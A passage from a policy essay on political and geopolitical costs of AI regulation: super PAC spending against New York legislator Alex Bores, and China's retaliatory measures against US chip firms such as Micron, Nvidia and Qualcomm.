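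According to The Verge Today, the network's committee, Think Big, spent $8.15 million against Bores. Some of its advertisements didn't mention AI safety and instead attacked Bores, a former employee of the data company Palantir, over Palantir's work for the immigration authorities. One of Palantir's founders was helping to pay for the campaign against him. Leading the Future evidently doubted that New York Democrats would reject a candidate for supporting AI regulation.

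Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39 percent to 35, according to City & State (2026). He told supporters that some of the most powerful people on the planet had "decided they wanted to make me an example" (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*).

Think Big's attacks on Bores may not have decided the race. Committees with technology money spent $19.4 million supporting him, more than twice what Think Big spent against him. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* attributes about $11 million of such support to Public First Action, the group linked to Anthropic. Lasher won by four points, so the attacks could have made the difference, but so could the endorsement he received from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman who had represented much of the area for decades.

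Campaign spending is lawful and voters had the final say, so "retaliation" is a slightly loose term for it. But the spending still penalizes someone for a policy position, and other legislators can see that. An $8 million campaign would frighten a state legislator whose last race cost a small fraction of that. The next legislator targeted can't count on the same help, either. Fortune (2026) reported after the primary that this was the only election so far in which both AI camps had fought over the same race.

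### China's measures against chip firms

The Chinese government has hurt American chip companies far more than any of these private disputes. These companies suffered because Washington restricted their exports and they obeyed, even when they had lobbied against the restrictions. Several Chinese measures followed American ones closely:

| US action | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first broad controls on AI chips | May 2023: ban on Micron's memory chips in critical infrastructure |
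| December 2, 2024: new limits on memory and chipmaking equipment | December 3: ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States; December 9: antitrust investigation of Nvidia |
| September 12, 2025: more Chinese firms on the Entity List | September 13: anti-dumping investigation of American analog chips; September 15: preliminary finding against Nvidia |
| September 29, 2025: Entity List extended to subsidiaries | October 10: antitrust investigation of Qualcomm |

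Beijing gave reasons other than retaliation each time. It said Micron's products had failed a security review, and it accused Qualcomm of not reporting an acquisition. But twice a Chinese measure came one day after an American rule, which is hard to attribute to chance. The Micron ban came seven months after an American rule, so its timing is much weaker evidence of retaliation.

Nvidia's case shows how two governments can make conflicting demands on a company. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later prohibited many of those sales. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the law on mergers and the conditions of the approval, but did not explain how. If the violation was a failure to supply chips, Nvidia could not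 have obeyed both governments. News reports put the possible fine at 1 to 10 percent of a year's sales. Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion in its fiscal year 2025, so a fine based on those sales would be $170 million to $1.7 billion. Nvidia said it complied with the law.

Apart from retaliating, Beijing also wants to help Chinese chipmakers. Measures meant as retaliation should end when Washington relents, while measures meant to protect Chinese companies should continue. The evidence is mixed. After a trade truce in November 2025, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, and China suspended its ban on exporting the metals. Both measures seem to have been used for bargaining. But China had begun discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 within weeks of Washington's decision to allow them again, and it later restricted some H200 products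 as well. Protecting Huawei explains those decisions better than retaliation does.

China has also punished those who help enforce the controls. In October 2025 it put TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, on its list of "unreliable entities". Days earlier, the firm had found parts from Taiwan and South Korea in Huawei's AI chips.

A license that applied only to training inside the United States would give Beijing little reason to respond, because it wouldn't restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Beijing would have more reason to respond to controls built into the chips. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible "backdoors" in the H20, it pointed to American lawmakers' plans for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If Congress required the hardware licenses described earlier, Nvidia could lose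 sales even in countries that have no dispute with the United States.
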